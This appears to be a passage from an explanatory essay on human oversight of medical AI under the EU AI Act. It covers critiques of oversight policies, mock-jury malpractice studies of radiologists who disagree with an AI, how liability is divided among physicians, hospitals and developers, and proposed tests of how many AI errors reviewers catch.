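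The duties do not apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital could therefore keep using today's scan reader for years without Article 14 ever applying to it.

Medical AI may get further exemptions. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product rules protect people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements, which can include Article 14. In December 2025, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk rules don't apply directly, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The July 2026 regulation made this change for machinery but not for medical devices.

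The same regulation weakened the Act's training duty. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and found two problems. People cannot do what the policies ask, such as reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

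Green would require an agency to show with evidence that using an algorithm is justified at all and that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the case before the agency could go ahead.

The experiments in which clinicians often missed an AI's errors, even when errors were common, support Green's first point. His second point fits some systems better than others. He was writing about government algorithms, some of which are often wrong, such as scores predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The AI in the scan example makes 10 errors where a radiologist alone would make 300. If the hospital couldn't use the AI until it had proof that its radiologists could catch those 10 errors, its patients would face the higher error rate in the meantime.

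This problem largely disappears if the evidence has to match the claim. A hospital that calls its AI safe because radiologists review every reading should have to show that they catch the AI's errors. If it calls the AI safe because it is more accurate than radiologists, it should have to show that greater accuracy on its own patients.

### What a responsible person can do besides catching errors

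Defenders of human oversight can reply that a responsible person serves other purposes. One is contestability, meaning people affected by a decision can bring a challenge to someone with the power to change it. European data protection law already gives people this right for some fully automated decisions.

Hearing challenges is also easier than reviewing everything. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 benefit claims and wrongly refuses 10 of them. If 5 of those 10 claimants appeal, along with 100 whose claims were rightly refused, about one appeal in 21 is justified. Errors would therefore be nearly fifty times as common among the appeals as among all the decisions, and the claimants might bring facts that the AI never had. But the right to appeal doesn't protect people who don't know that something is wrong, such as a patient sent home with a missed bleed.

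Someone also needs the power to stop a system. Gaube and colleagues rank taking over when an AI fails as the least demanding form of effective oversight, one step below spotting its individual errors. A clinical lead can suspend an AI that reads scans because its error rate has risen, even if the lead couldn't find any of those errors on the scans. But the lead needs figures from many patients, and enough authority to keep the AI suspended when people complain about the delays.

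Both purposes are good reasons to name a responsible person, but neither is a reason to have a radiologist approve all 10,000 readings. They also don't answer Green's objection if the hospital uses that radiologist's signature to assure patients that the readings are correct.

### What mock jurors made of disagreement

Doctors also have to think about lawsuits, whatever the regulations say. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated malpractice cases run by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. More than 1,300 people took part (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

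When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Both percentages were lower when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Fewer participants sided with the patient when they learned the AI's error rate.

That last result may not help radiologists who use a very accurate AI. In the scan example, about 98% of the AI's "yes" answers are correct, and a jury that heard this figure might judge a radiologist more harshly for overruling one. A fairer figure would cover only the "yes" answers that the radiologist disputes. The radiologist is right in about 9 of 24 such disputes, so disputing a "yes" isn't reckless in itself.

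The cases give radiologists a reason to defer whenever the AI reports a finding. A radiologist who overrules a correct finding may face a jury, while accepting a false one usually just leads to another scan, which the radiologist doesn't pay for. Bernstein worries that this will encourage "defensive medicine", in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves.

How much this would cost depends on the AI. The one in the scan example raises 9 or 10 false alarms a month, so following up all of them at $200 each would cost about $1,900, a reasonable price for avoiding missed bleeds. An AI that wrongly flagged 5% of the scans without a bleed would raise 475 a month, and a radiologist who was afraid to dismiss any of them would order $95,000 of unnecessary scans.

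The radiologist's procedure also affected blame. In a follow-up with the brain-bleed case, the AI again flagged the scan and the radiologist again saw no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The mistake and the injury were the same, so participants were judging how the radiologist had worked. Juries can sensibly consider this, but hospitals could then adopt double reading for legal protection without finding out whether it helps patients. In the heart-sound experiment, recording an answer first didn't improve physicians' final decisions.

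Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. Both cases involved an AI that was right, so they provide little evidence about doctors who make a mistake by following an AI.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2,000 Americans recruited in 2020 judged a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, physicians who accepted the advice were less exposed to liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection. Here too, physicians often protected themselves best by agreeing with the AI.

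### Blame without control

Agreeing with the AI doesn't always protect the doctor, because vendors' contracts can leave the doctor responsible either way. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

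The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, despite having little control over what happened. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, which they suggested is because the physician appears to control the technology.

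Suppose an AI update causes 1,000 wrong readings in a month and radiologists catch half of them. The other 500 go out in reports signed by a radiologist. Each report looks like one person's lapse, and a lawyer who sees only one may never discover the common cause. Blaming the radiologists would also do little to prevent a repetition if they couldn't have recognised most of the errors they missed.

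A court could ask whether a competent colleague would have caught the error under the same conditions. An expert witness who already knows about the bleed can't answer that fairly. A panel that doesn't know may still set too high a standard if its members expect to find something, since the mammogram readers missed far fewer cancers in a laboratory test than in their ordinary work. A better test would be to add the scan and the AI's answer, unannounced, to several radiologists' normal queues. If nine out of ten missed the bleed, the original radiologist was probably not negligent.

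### Matching duties to what each party can see

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, wants legislation to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association's framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Hospitals and others that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the harm its errors cause. The association is arguing for its own members, but a doctor who couldn't refuse the tool, and often couldn't have recognised its error, has a strong case for protection.

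Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

Developers do have one clear advantage, which is that they can pool error reports from many hospitals. Suppose an update causes two extra missed bleeds a month at each of 100 hospitals, and half of them are eventually discovered. A radiologist in a department of ten would learn of about one a year from their own patients. The hospital would learn of one a month, which it could easily put down to chance. The developer could learn of 100 a month, provided the hospitals reported them.

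| Who | What they can see | Duties that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One patient at a time, including facts the AI lacked | Follow the agreed procedure, use those facts and report suspected faults |
| Deployer | Overrides, workloads and outcomes across the organisation | Set workloads, measure what reviewers catch, follow up patients and suspend the AI if necessary |
| Developer | Reports from every customer, training data and changes between versions | Publish error rates for each kind of case, trace shared causes, and repair faults and warn customers |

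Moving all the liability to developers would create new problems. A developer that paid for every missed bleed but for no false alarms could protect itself by making its AI flag far more scans. Radiologists would also have less reason to be careful with what they control. A radiologist who signs readings without opening the images should be held responsible, however good the AI is.

### What a requirement based on evidence would specify

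Article 14 calls for effective oversight but sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Regulators could still add a minimum through technical standards, because the Act presumes that a system complies if it meets the official European standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems, covering quality management, had appeared by then. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

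A useful requirement would first make the deployer state what review is meant to achieve, since a person reviewing the AI's output can be more accurate than a person working alone and still less accurate than the AI alone. It would then set a minimum detection rate, *d*, and a maximum false override rate, *f*. To show with 95% confidence that *d* is above 50%, reviewers would have to catch at least 59 of 100 planted errors. At 40 planted errors a month, that test would take two and a half months. If the AI is wrong on 0.1% of readings, *f* would also have to be below about 0.05% for review to improve accuracy. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 6,000 correct readings with no false overrides.

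The conditions of the test matter as much as the limits. Reviewers should face their normal workload, including the usual stream of approval requests that wears down their attention. Someone other than the vendor or the reviewers' manager should choose the planted errors, which should include real mistakes that earlier reviewers missed. The deployer should repeat the test after a major update to the AI or a large increase in workload.

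The requirement would also have to specify what happens when reviewers fail. A hospital could reduce their workload, send them only the riskier cases, and test them again. If they still missed most of the errors, the hospital would have to stop counting their review as a safeguard. It would then have to either find other evidence to justify using the AI, such as its accuracy and the outcomes of past patients, or stop using it. The hospital should also stop asking radiologists to sign for readings they have no realistic way to judge.
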